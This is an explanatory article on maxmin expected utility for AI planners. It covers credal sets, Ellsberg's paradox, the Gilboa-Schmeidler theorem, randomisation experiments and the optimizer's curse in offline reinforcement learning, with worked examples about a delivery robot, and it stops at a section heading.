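# Maxmin expected utility for AI planners: the case for planning against the worst plausible model, and the objections to it

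## Planning with an imperfect model: three rules for choosing a plan

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing a plan when several descriptions of the world are plausible and nobody knows how likely each one is to be right. The planner calculates each plan's average result under every description, scores the plan by its lowest average, and picks the plan with the highest score. The rule comes from economics and statistics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy five axioms ranks options this way, for some measure of value and some set of probability distributions. The rule is relevant to AI systems that plan with models learned from data, because such models contain errors and a search for the best plan tends to select plans that depend on those errors.

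### Planners, world models and overrated plans

A planner is a program that compares possible courses of action before a machine carries one out. It needs a world model, which is a description, usually learned, that gives the probability of each outcome of each plan. It also needs a utility: a number for every outcome that measures how good the outcome would be. Write $P(x \mid a)$ for the probability that model $P$ gives to outcome $x$ if the machine follows plan $a$, and $u(x)$ for the utility of $x$. The expected utility of the plan is then its average value under that one model:

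$$EU_P(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\,u(x).$$

Engineers often minimise a cost instead of maximising a utility, which is equivalent. They also often search over policies, which are branching plans that assign an action to every situation the machine might meet. *Back on Track* (2026), a method for correcting a robot's learned behaviour while it works, takes a simpler approach. Its planner optimises a sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, executes only the first part, and then returns control.

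A planner that picks the plan with the highest score tends to pick one its model overrates. Suppose ten plans are each worth 5, and the model scores each plan 2 too high or 2 too low, independently and with equal probability. The errors average out to zero, but the top score is 7 unless all ten scores are too low, a 1 in 1,024 chance. So the planner nearly always expects 7 and gets 5. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the optimizer's curse. Better modelling does not remove it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) showed that model-based estimates of a chosen policy's benefit can be far too high even when the model is accurate, well calibrated and from the right family, the data come from random assignment, and the analysts split their sample. When the plans are equally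 good, the mistake leads only to disappointment, but it does more harm when the overrated plan is a bad one. Choosing a plan because the model wrongly scores it too high is called model exploitation. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) explains that a plan can score well because it is good or because the model overrates it, and that a longer search can turn up more overrated plans.

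*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which turns on rankings and ignores the size of the errors. Two models $P$ and $Q$ are exploitable if there are plans $a$ and $b$ with

$$EU_P(a) > EU_P(b) \quad\text{and}\quad EU_Q(b) > EU_Q(a).$$

If $P$ is the planner's model and $Q$ is the world, the planner prefers $a$ but ought to prefer $b$. The paper proves that when the planner may choose among all policies, including those that change over time, any two models will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value.

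### Risk, ambiguity and credal sets

One response is to keep several models instead of trusting one. The planner must then decide how much weight each deserves, and there may be no good answer. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the kind that people cannot measure. An insurer can count losses across many similar cases, but a person judging a one-off venture has no similar cases to count. Decision theorists now call the unmeasurable kind ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, according to Hill's (2018) survey, *Decision under Uncertainty*. If two learned models fit a robot's records equally well, the robot faces ambiguity about which to use, although each model on its own contains only risk.

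Knight did not think that his distinction between risk and uncertainty had to change how people act. He wrote that someone facing a single isolated case expresses their opinion as odds and feels towards it as towards any other probability, though he had reservations about this. Much of the dispute over maxmin expected utility is still about whether turning ignorance into odds is the only rational response to it.

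Those who refuse to do so usually represent ambiguity by a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions that are all treated as plausible and given no weights. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces the idea to Levi's work on credal probability and Walley's framework for imprecise probabilities. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary. If a robot knew only that the chance of a clear path was strictly above 0.5, that chance could be arbitrarily close to 0.5 but would have no lowest value, so the set would have no worst member to plan against. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, so if $P$ and $Q$ belong to it, $\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ does too for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

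Someone still has to decide which distributions are plausible. One way is to keep every model whose likelihood, given the training data, is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best model's. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) starts from this principle. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 leaves only the best-fitting predictions. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, the set grows until it contains every distribution. The data do not determine $\alpha$, so someone has to choose it.

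Convexity may look like a lot to ask of a robot that has two models, because it fills the gap between them with a continuum of others. For the worst case this makes no difference. The expected utility of a plan under a mixture of models is the same mixture of its expected utilities:

$$EU_{\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q}(a) = \lambda\,EU_P(a) + (1-\lambda)\,EU_Q(a).$$

An average of two numbers is never below the smaller one, so adding all mixtures of the models to the set (taking the convex hull) cannot reduce a plan's lowest value. Adding them cannot raise the lowest value either, because the original models are still in the set. A planner that starts from a short list of models therefore needs to check only those models.

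### One table, three choices

Suppose a delivery robot has three plans: a shortcut across a yard, the main road, or staying at the depot. Two models, $M_1$ and $M_2$, fit its past runs. The shortcut is worth 30 if the yard is passable and −50 if the robot gets stuck. Under $M_1$ the yard is passable with probability 0.9, so the shortcut's expected utility is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−50) = 22. Under $M_2$ the probability is 0.5, so the expected utility is 15 − 25 = −10. The main road is worth 12 in light traffic and −18 in heavy traffic. Under $M_1$ traffic is light with probability 0.9, so the road's expected utility is 10.8 − 1.8 = 9. Under $M_2$ the probability is two-thirds, so the expected utility is 8 − 6 = 2. Staying is worth 4 under both models.

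| Plan | Value under M1 | Value under M2 | Equal-weight mean | Minimum | Regret under M1 | Regret under M2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 22 | −10 | **6** | −10 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Main road | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 13 | 2 | **13** |
| Stay | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The shortcut ranks first under $M_1$ and last under $M_2$, so the two models are exploitable in the strict sense. A planner that trusted $M_1$ alone would cross the yard expecting 22, but would lose 10 on average if the world matched $M_2$. Hill describes a unanimity rule, which ranks one plan above another only if it does better under every distribution in the set. No plan in the table does better than another under both models, so this rule gives no preference between any two of them, and the robot needs a further rule to choose.

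**Expected utility** requires a weight. If $w$ is the probability that $M_1$ is right, the planner chooses

$$\arg\max_a \; \big[\, w\,EU_{M_1}(a) + (1-w)\,EU_{M_2}(a) \,\big].$$

With equal weights the shortcut scores (22 − 10)/2 = 6, the main road (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5 and staying (4 + 4)/2 = 4, so the robot takes the shortcut by a thin margin. For a general weight $w$, the shortcut is worth $32w - 10$ and the main road $7w + 2$, so the shortcut is best only when $w$ exceeds 0.48. The main road is best between 2/7 (about 0.29) and 0.48, and staying is best below 2/7. Each plan is best for some $w$, which makes all three "E-admissible" in the vocabulary of *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026). Justifying the shortcut over the main road therefore requires a reason to choose a weight of 0.5 over one of 0.45.

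**Maxmin expected utility** does without the weight. For a credal set $C$, the planner chooses

$$\arg\max_a \; \min_{P \in C} \; EU_P(a).$$

Statisticians also call this rule Γ-maximin. The lowest value is −10 for the shortcut, 2 for the main road and 4 for staying, so the robot stays. The model in $C$ that gives the lowest value can differ from plan to plan. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that if $C$ contains only one distribution, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

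**Minimax regret**, which Savage proposed, also does without the weight, but it measures each plan against the best that the robot could have done. The regret of plan $a$ under model $P$ is its shortfall from the best plan under that model, and the planner makes the largest shortfall as small as possible:

$$\arg\min_a \; \max_{P \in C} \; \Big[\, \max_b EU_P(b) - EU_P(a) \,\Big].$$

Under $M_1$ the best plan is the shortcut, worth 22. The regrets are 22 − 22 = 0 for the shortcut, 22 − 9 = 13 for the main road and 22 − 4 = 18 for staying. Under $M_2$ the best plan is to stay, worth 4, and the regrets are 4 − (−10) = 14 for the shortcut, 4 − 2 = 2 for the main road and 4 − 4 = 0 for staying. The largest regrets are 14, 13 and 18 respectively, so the robot takes the main road, which is second best under both models. Including mixtures of $M_1$ and $M_2$ changes nothing here either. A plan's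 shortfall from each rival is linear in $w$, so its largest shortfall always occurs at $M_1$ or $M_2$.

With the same two models and the same utilities, the robot chooses a different plan under each of the three rules. This assumes the robot picks one plan without randomising. The assumption matters for minimax regret, because a robot that took the shortcut with probability 0.44 and the main road otherwise would have a regret of 7.28 under both models, well below 13. Randomising would not help under maxmin expected utility, because no plan is worth more than 4 under $M_2$ and a random mixture of plans cannot be worth more than the best plan in it.

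### A worst average and a worst outcome

Maxmin expected utility ranks plans by their lowest expected utility across the plausible models. It is easily confused with a more extreme rule, usually named after the statistician Abraham Wald, which ranks plans by their worst possible outcome. To see the difference, suppose that staying at the depot is not entirely safe. On 99 days in 100 nothing happens and staying is worth 5, but on the remaining day thieves break in and it is worth −95. These odds are the same in both models. The expected utility of staying is still 4.95 − 0.95 = 4, so a planner that follows maxmin expected utility stays. A planner that follows Wald's rule would compare −50 for the shortcut, −18 for the main road and −95 for staying, and would take the main road.

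The burglary is a risk with known odds, and maxmin expected utility averages over it just as expected utility does. It assumes the worst only when choosing the model. Löhr and colleagues describe a family of rules for minimising loss, in which one setting controls how far the planner concentrates on the largest losses. At one end all losses count and the result is maxmin expected utility, which they describe as averse to ambiguity and neutral towards risk. At the other end only the worst outcome that the credal set allows matters, and the result is Wald's rule. The two rules also coincide when the credal set contains every distribution, since for any plan some distribution puts all its probability on the worst outcome. How cautious maxmin expected utility is therefore depends heavily on the size of the set.

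Wald's name can cause confusion here. Gilboa and Schmeidler connect their rule to his minimax criterion as used in statistics, where the statistician considers the worst case over possible probability distributions but still averages within each one. They distinguish that criterion from Savage's minimax regret.

### The dispute over the rule

Decision theorists raise three objections to maxmin expected utility. First, they call the rule irrational because it can violate the sure-thing principle, Savage's axiom that a choice between two plans should ignore the cases in which both give the same result. Second, a planner that follows the rule may abandon the plan it judged best at the start after learning something new. Third, the choice of plan depends on how somebody chose the credal set, and a wide set can make the planner far too cautious.

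The case for planning against the worst plausible model rests on the optimizer's curse. A planner that searches many plans with one model tends to find plans that the model overrates. Maxmin expected utility scores each plan by its lowest expected utility under any plausible model, so one model's overestimate cannot raise the score above what the other models allow.

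## Ellsberg's urns and the charge of irrationality

The best-known choice that breaks the sure-thing principle comes from Daniel Ellsberg. His *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow. The bettor doesn't know how many are black. One ball is drawn at random, and a winning bet pays 100. The bettor chooses between betting on red and on black, and then between betting on red-or-yellow and on black-or-yellow.

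### The three-colour urn

| Bet | If red | If black | If yellow | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | **33.3** | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Red-or-yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Black-or-yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | **66.7** | 66.7 |

People very often prefer red to black and also prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, Ellsberg reported. No single probability distribution fits both preferences. Write $p_R$, $p_B$ and $p_Y$ for the probabilities of the three colours. An expected-utility maximiser with these preferences would need

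$$p_R > p_B \quad\text{and}\quad p_B + p_Y > p_R + p_Y.$$

Subtracting $p_Y$ from both sides of the second inequality gives $p_B > p_R$, which contradicts the first. Changing the utility of money does not remove the contradiction, because every bet pays either 100 or nothing, so an expected-utility maximiser chooses the bet more likely to win, however much they dislike risk. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, questions this argument, which relies on Savage's own theory to rule out risk aversion.

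The two preferences also break the sure-thing principle, which requires the bettor to ignore any outcome in which both options pay the same. If the ball is yellow, red and black both pay nothing, while red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow both pay 100. Ignoring the yellow balls makes the two choices identical, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow.

Maxmin expected utility produces the pattern Ellsberg described. The natural credal set gives red a probability of 1/3 and lets black have any probability from 0 to 2/3. The planner chooses red over black because red's lowest expected value is 33.3 and black's is 0. It chooses black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow because the lowest expected values are 66.7 and 33.3. It evaluates the bet on black as if the urn had no black balls, and the bet on red-or-yellow as if the urn had no yellow balls. Because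 these are different distributions, no single distribution can reproduce its preferences.

Two other cautious rules do not give this pattern. A planner that looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent in both choices, because every bet can pay nothing. Minimax regret also gives ties, because each bet has a maximum regret of 33.3 against its alternative.

Ellsberg preferred a milder rule. He argued that looking only at the worst distribution throws away whatever evidence the bettor has. His rule scores a bet by a weighted average of its expected value under the bettor's best estimate and its lowest expected value. With a best estimate of one third for each colour and a weight of 1/4 on that estimate, black scores 8.3 and red-or-yellow scores 41.7, while the other two bets keep their values of 33.3 and 66.7, so the choices stay the same. Maxmin expected utility gives the same scores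 with a smaller credal set, in which the probability of black runs from 1/12 to 7/12. It leads to Ellsberg's two choices for any credal set that includes both a distribution where black is less likely than red and one where black is more likely, so the pattern does not depend on extreme caution.

### Savage's defence of his axiom

Savage defended the sure-thing principle by considering cases separately. Suppose the bettor would choose red over black on learning that the ball is not yellow, and would not care which bet they held on learning that it is yellow. They would not want to swap red-or-yellow for black-or-yellow in either case, so they should not want to swap before they know whether the ball is yellow. Savage thought that people accept hardly any other principle of choice outside logic so readily.

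Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices can reject the assumption that the yellow balls do not matter. Adding yellow to a bet on black gives the bettor known odds, because the black and yellow balls total 60, whereas adding yellow to a bet on red makes known odds unknown. According to Hill, the central complaint against the standard theory is that it does not let the amount of evidence behind a probability affect a choice. Savage's argument also depends on what the bettor would do after learning something, and a maxmin planner's choices after a signal raise separate difficulties.

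Ellsberg also anticipated the objection that the cautious bettor counts bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already gives them their proper weight. In the delivery robot's table, the shortcut's equal-weight score of 6 already includes the loss of 10 under $M_2$. Ellsberg gave the practical reply that when the evidence cannot settle the estimate, his rule favours actions whose value depends little on it. The shortcut is worth 6 only if equal weights are right, whereas staying is worth 4 under any weights. He admitted that the rule also favours familiar actions, sometimes risky ones, over innovations.

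He also reported how several prominent theorists responded. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa was tempted to violate them, felt guilty about it and went back to his analysis. Savage was among those who violated the axioms and still wanted to keep their choices after thinking them over. These responses make it harder to explain all the violations as careless mistakes, though they are anecdotal evidence from a small and unusual group and do not show that the choices are reasonable.

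### What Gilboa and Schmeidler proved

Someone could make Ellsberg's choices in a few urn examples without following a coherent rule in general. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, published in its final form in 1989, gives conditions under which a person who makes those choices does follow one. The theorem is about acts, which assign to each possible state of the world a lottery with known odds. In the urn example, the states are the three colours the drawn ball could be, and a bet on red is the act that pays 100 for certain if the ball is red and nothing otherwise. A half-and-half mixture of two acts uses a fair coin toss in each state to decide which act pays.

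Four of the axioms also hold for ordinary expected utility:

- Weak order: the person can compare any two acts, and if they rank $f$ above $g$ and $g$ above $h$, they rank $f$ above $h$.
- Continuity: if $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and some other mixture is worse. No act is infinitely good or bad.
- Monotonicity: if $f$ gives a result at least as good as $g$ in every state, then $f$ is at least as good as $g$.
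- Non-degeneracy: the person strictly prefers at least one act to another.

Expected utility also requires full independence. If $f$ is at least as good as $g$, then mixing both with any third act $h$, in the same proportions, must leave the ranking unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker axiom, certainty-independence, requires this only when $h$ is constant, meaning that it gives the same lottery in every state. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, explain the change with an example that carries over to the urn. A bettor may regard black and yellow as equally good bets. Mixing each equally with a bet on black leaves the black bet unchanged but turns the yellow bet into a coin toss between the two colours, which wins with probability 1/3 however many of the 60 balls are black. The bettor can reasonably prefer the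 coin toss, because the mixing removed the ambiguity from the yellow bet only. Mixing with a constant act cannot remove the ambiguity from just one of the bets.

The remaining axiom, uncertainty aversion, favors hedging by requiring that if a person finds $f$ and $g$ equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the urn example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a maxmin value of 0, while a coin toss between the two bets has a value of 33.3.

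The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of distributions such that

$$f \succsim g \iff \min_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

Here $f \succsim g$ means that $f$ is at least as good as $g$, and $u(f(s))$ is the expected utility of the lottery that $f$ gives in state $s$. (With infinitely many states, an integral replaces the sum.) Economists call the members of $C$ priors. Non-degeneracy makes $C$ unique. Without it, the person is indifferent between all options, and any set would represent those preferences.

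The proof constructs $C$ from the preferences. A person's choices between lotteries with known odds determine $u$, up to the choice of zero and unit. The value of each act is the utility of a lottery that the person finds equally good. Uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence together imply that the value of a mixture of two acts is at least the same mixture of their values. A function with this property equals, at each act, the lowest value given by a family of linear functions. Monotonicity and certainty-independence imply that the weights in each linear function are non-negative and add up to 1, so each function is an average under some probability distribution, and these distributions generate $C$.

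Suppose a bettor facing the urn finds the bet on black as good as a known 20% chance of winning 100, and the bet on red-or-yellow as good as a known 45% chance. The lowest probability of black in the bettor's set is then 0.20. The lowest probability of red-or-yellow is 0.45, so the highest probability of black is 0.55, because red-or-yellow wins whenever black does not.

This construction does not tie the set to evidence. Another bettor with the same information might give different answers and so have a different set. Gilboa and colleagues note that the set describes behaviour and need not match any probabilities the decision-maker is given. Hill adds that if two people have the same utility function, the more ambiguity-averse one always has the larger set. A large set may therefore reflect a lack of information, a strong dislike of ambiguity, or both. If the set had to contain every probability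 the information allows, a bet on black from an urn of unknown composition would be worth less than a bet on black from an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white ones, a degree of caution that Hill calls extreme.

Nehring (2016) makes a related point, that theorems of this kind describe a class of behaviour compactly but do not explain it. Ellsberg's choices might come from attitudes to risk that vary with its source, or from a failure to use probabilities coherently. The theorem shows that anyone who accepts all the axioms must accept the rule, but it does not prove the preferences rational, since a critic can still reject one of the axioms. For a machine the direction is reversed, because its designers start with a credal set and the planner's preferences follow from it. The planner will satisfy the axioms even if every model in the set is badly wrong.

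### Two standards of rational choice

Gilboa and colleagues answer the charge of irrationality by separating two standards. A choice is objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. In their model, the unanimity rule represents objectively rational preferences and maxmin expected utility represents subjectively rational ones.

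Unanimity ranks none of the options in the robot's table, but the robot still has to choose one. Gilboa and colleagues add two conditions to unanimity. The first, consistency, requires the final ranking to respect every objectively rational preference. The second, caution, requires the person to treat a constant option as at least as good as an uncertain one, unless every prior makes the uncertain one at least as good. Staying at the depot is constant, and both routes are worth less than staying under $M_2$, so caution ranks staying at least as high as either route. With the standard conditions on the two rankings, consistency and caution yield maxmin expected utility over the same set of priors that unanimity uses.

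Almost everything controversial is in the caution condition. Gilboa and colleagues call it much more demanding than consistency and accept that it makes the rule extreme when the set represents hard evidence. Without it, the person can take the minimum over a smaller set. Replacing it with full independence reduces that smaller set to a single prior, which gives ordinary expected utility. Their argument shows that a maxmin planner can defend its choice without contradicting anything that every plausible model supports, but it gives an expected-utility maximiser no reason to change their mind. Gilboa and colleagues also say that which axioms people accept is an empirical matter that depends on which arguments convince them.

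### Raiffa's coin and what people do when they hear about it

One urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls. A second holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on white than on green or yellow. Raiffa (1961) tried to change their minds by advising them to toss a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. Whichever color is drawn, the coin picks it half the time, so the chance of winning is 50% whatever the second urn contains, compared with 49% for white.

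The argument succeeds against a bettor who can use the coin and still chooses white, but it does not refute maxmin expected utility. A maxmin planner that can commit to the coin values it at 50 and white at 49, so it takes the coin. The axiom of uncertainty aversion is in effect a preference for hedges of this kind. Commitment is difficult because, once the coin has landed, the bettor holds a bet on one colour with unknown odds and would like to toss again or go back to white.

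Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested whether people drop the preference for white when somebody explains the coin. Each of the 364 participants made a single choice for a prize. All could bet on white, green or yellow, and some could choose the coin instead. A third party would toss it after drawing the balls, so participants could not go back on it. Before choosing, some participants watched one or two short videos. One explained Raiffa's reasoning, colour by colour. The other explained that, after either result of the toss, the bettor does not know the chance of winning. Neither recommended a bet. Participants without the coin option first heard that they could imagine tossing one.

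| Videos watched | Chose white, no coin option | Chose white, coin option | Chose the coin, when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% (26 of 58) | 37% (20 of 54) | 26% |
| Raiffa's reasoning | 27% (12 of 44) | 29% (14 of 48) | 67% |
| Unknown odds after the toss | not run | 41% (18 of 44) | 41% |
| Both | **58%** (35 of 60) | **23%** (13 of 56) | 55% |

After a balanced explanation, the share choosing white fell from 37% to 23% in the group with the coin but rose from 45% to 58% in the group without it. If the preference for known odds were only a mistake, the share should have fallen in both groups. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that people find ambiguity aversion reasonable, because the explanation made white more popular only in the group where the theory permits choosing it.

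The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the percentages suggest. The change in choices without the coin option is not statistically significant (p = 0.142), and the fall in choices of white with it is borderline (p = 0.057). The difference between 58% and 23% is highly significant (p < 0.001), but the researchers decided to test it after seeing the data. When participants without the coin option watched only the video of Raiffa's reasoning, the share choosing white fell to 27%, so the outcome depended on which arguments they heard. Among those without the coin option, 17% said the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3% of those who had it. Even after both videos and with a better bet available, 23% still chose white, which no version of maxmin expected utility can explain. Still, the experiment counts against the simple claim that people give up ambiguity aversion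 once they understand the problem.

The preference is also less stable than a single choice suggests. Kuzmics and colleagues cite four studies, published between 2012 and 2019, in which each participant made several decisions. Relatively few chose consistently, and those who did tended to be neutral towards ambiguity. Confusion is one possible explanation. Halevy (2007) found that many people who make Ellsberg's choices also misjudge lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries, although Abdellaoui and colleagues (2015) found a much weaker link.

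Another explanation is that inconsistent choices can be a hedge. Suppose both of Ellsberg's bets depend on the same ball. Betting on red and on black-or-yellow then pays a total of 100 whatever colour is drawn, and so does betting on black and on red-or-yellow. A maxmin bettor who considers the two decisions together has no reason to prefer either pair, and an experimenter who looks at each decision separately may wrongly conclude that the bettor has no settled attitude. Kuzmics and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person only one choice.

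The number of colours matters too. Hill reports that people tend to bet on the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two. How the experimenter creates the ambiguity seems to matter less. Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024) compared four methods in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?* and found them broadly interchangeable.

### A prior behind every maxmin plan

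Raiffa's coin illustrates a general result from statistics. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not best on average for some prior, there is one that is and that does at least as well whatever the truth is. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, applied this result to ambiguity. Someone who decides in Wald's way may have preferences that fit no single prior, but always chooses as if maximising expected utility, even when following the minimax rule.

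The minimax theorem shows why this holds for maxmin expected utility. Suppose there are finitely many basic plans and outcomes, and the planner may randomise over plans and must then carry out the result. The theorem guarantees that

$$\max_a \min_{P \in C} EU_P(a) \;=\; \min_{P \in C} \max_a EU_P(a).$$

$V$ denotes this common value. The right-hand side is the best achievable expected utility under each distribution, minimised over the distributions in $C$. The minimising distribution, $P^*$, is the least favourable prior. No plan is worth more than $V$ under $P^*$. A maxmin plan $a^*$ is worth at least $V$ under every distribution in $C$, including $P^*$. So $a^*$ is worth exactly $V$ under $P^*$, and no other plan does better under that prior.

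In the robot's table, the maxmin plan is to stay, and $V$ is 4. Staying also maximises expected utility whenever $w$, the probability of $M_1$, is at most 2/7, so every prior in that range is least favourable. Someone who watched the robot stay could not tell whether it was following maxmin expected utility or maximising expected utility while giving $M_1$ a probability of 20%.

The result depends on randomising. Ellsberg reported that many people would still bet on red over yellow after he removed one red ball from his urn, leaving 29 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. If the bettor must choose a single colour, the maxmin choice is red, which is worth 32.6. But red is not best under any prior, because either black or yellow must have an expected count of at least 30. If the bettor can commit to a fair coin toss between black and yellow, the toss is worth 33.7 under every distribution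 and becomes the maxmin choice. It is also a best plan under a prior where the expected counts of black and yellow are both 30.

An ambiguity-averse investor who already knows the price of an asset may refuse to buy or sell it over a wide range of prices, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, show that if investors instead use limit orders, which fix in advance the prices at which they will trade, their behaviour is indistinguishable from that of an expected-utility maximiser.

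If a planner commits to one complete plan and can randomise, followers of Savage can use the result to argue that maxmin expected utility offers no new behaviour, since each plan it recommends is one they could have reached with some prior. Its defenders can reply that nobody can therefore call the chosen plan irrational on its own, and that the planner found it without having to justify a value for $w$.

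The two sides still disagree about where the prior comes from. Savage's theory starts with a prior and keeps it when the available plans change. The least favourable prior is calculated from the plans and their utilities, so it can change when they do. In the original urn, a bettor offered only red and black chooses as if the probability of black were at most 1/3. Offered only red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow, the same bettor chooses as if it were at least 1/3. A bettor who took the choices one at a time and paid 1 each time to get the preferred bet would need a probability of black no higher than 0.323 for the first choice and no lower than 0.343 for the second. A maxmin bettor who planned both choices together would not pay, because the two bets available without paying, black and red-or-yellow, together guarantee 100.

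## A planner that searches a learned model and exploits its errors

While a bettor at Ellsberg's urn compares a handful of bets, a planner may compare thousands of plans using a model it learned from records. Such a search gives the planner a reason for caution, whatever its attitude to unknown odds.

The problem is most serious in offline reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. In the offline version, the program learns from a fixed dataset, such as health records or logs of human driving, and cannot try out actions as it learns. A common approach is to fit a world model to the data and use it to plan.

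A program that can act while it learns will carry out a plan it overrates, get a poor result and lower its estimate. An offline learner gets no such result before deployment, so its worst overestimates go uncorrected and can lead it to choose a bad plan.

### Why the errors do not cancel out

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that unbiased estimates do not protect a planner that picks the highest one. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of plan $i$ and $V_i$ for its estimate, and suppose that each estimate is right on average. Let $i^*$ be the plan with the highest estimate and $j$ the plan with the highest true value. Then

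$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j.$$

The first inequality holds because no plan is worth more than $\mu_j$, and the second because no estimate is higher than $V_{i^*}$. The estimates do not affect which plan is truly best, so the error $V_j - \mu_j$ averages zero. The planner's disappointment, on the left, therefore averages zero or more.

If every plan is truly worth 0 and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.56 for two plans, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. These figures are from Smith and Winkler, as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The average keeps rising as plans are added, though more and more slowly, and the same calculation gives about 3.24 for 1,000 plans and 4.86 for a million.

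Disappointment is greatest when the plans are equally good. If three plans are truly worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 and the planner picks the best plan 98% of the time. The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which reports that a simulation error had made the original ones too low (0.22 instead of 0.54 in the first case).

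Errors that the plans share do less harm. Suppose two equally good plans each look too good or too bad by the same amount, with equal probability, and the planner picks the one that looks better. If the errors are independent, at least one plan looks too good 75% of the time, so the planner overestimates its choice that often. If the errors always coincide, it overestimates its choice only half the time, and its expectation is right on average.

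*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that an inflated expectation does not by itself make a decision bad. If only their estimates distinguish the plans, and the errors are all the same size, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and subtracting the same amount from every score does not change which plan that is. The planner chooses worse when some errors are larger than others, because the search then favours the plans it knows least about.

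### A margin that grows with the search

Suppose the planner can also choose a plan that it knows is worth exactly 1. Every other plan is worth 0, and the planner's estimates of those plans have the same errors as before. The planner could protect itself by subtracting a margin from each uncertain estimate. The table gives the chance that it still chooses a worthless plan.

| Uncertain plans searched | Average top estimate | No margin | Margin of 2 | Margin of 3.5 |
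|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% | 1.3% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | nearly 100% | **74%** | **0.3%** |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 97% |

A margin of 2 is ample for ten plans. With 1,000 plans, the best typically scores 3.24 − 2 = 1.24 and beats the known plan. A margin of 3.5 is large enough to prevent this, but it is too small for a search over a million plans.

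Subtracting a margin is a form of maxmin expected utility. Suppose the plausible models are those that put the value of each uncertain plan $i$ within $c$ of its estimate, $V_i$. The lowest plausible value of plan $i$ is then $V_i - c$, while the known plan is still worth 1, so a maxmin planner makes the same choices as a planner that subtracts $c$ from each uncertain plan's estimate.

How large should $c$ be? Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use a standard bound. For $k$ plans, each tried $n_i$ times with results whose standard deviation is about 1, the margin is

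$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_i}}, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{2\log(k/\delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the planner will accept of overrating any plan by more than its margin. With one trial per plan and $\delta$ = 5%, the margin is 3.26 for ten plans, 4.45 for 1,000 and 5.80 for a million. These figures err on the safe side. In the example above a margin of about 2.9 already keeps the failure rate at 5% for 1,000 plans, because the known plan has a head start of 1.

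The formula also helps decide how well a model must fit to count as plausible, which the data alone could not settle. With normally distributed errors, a value $c$ standard errors away from the estimate has a likelihood of $e^{-c^2/2}$ relative to the best-fitting value. Setting $c = \beta$ gives exactly $\delta/k$. A planner that keeps every model with a relative likelihood of at least $\alpha$ should therefore divide $\alpha$ by ten when it searches ten times as many plans. This answer is only partial, because somebody must still choose $\delta$, and plans are hard to count when thousands of them are slight variations on one another and share most of their errors.

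### The Bayesian reply

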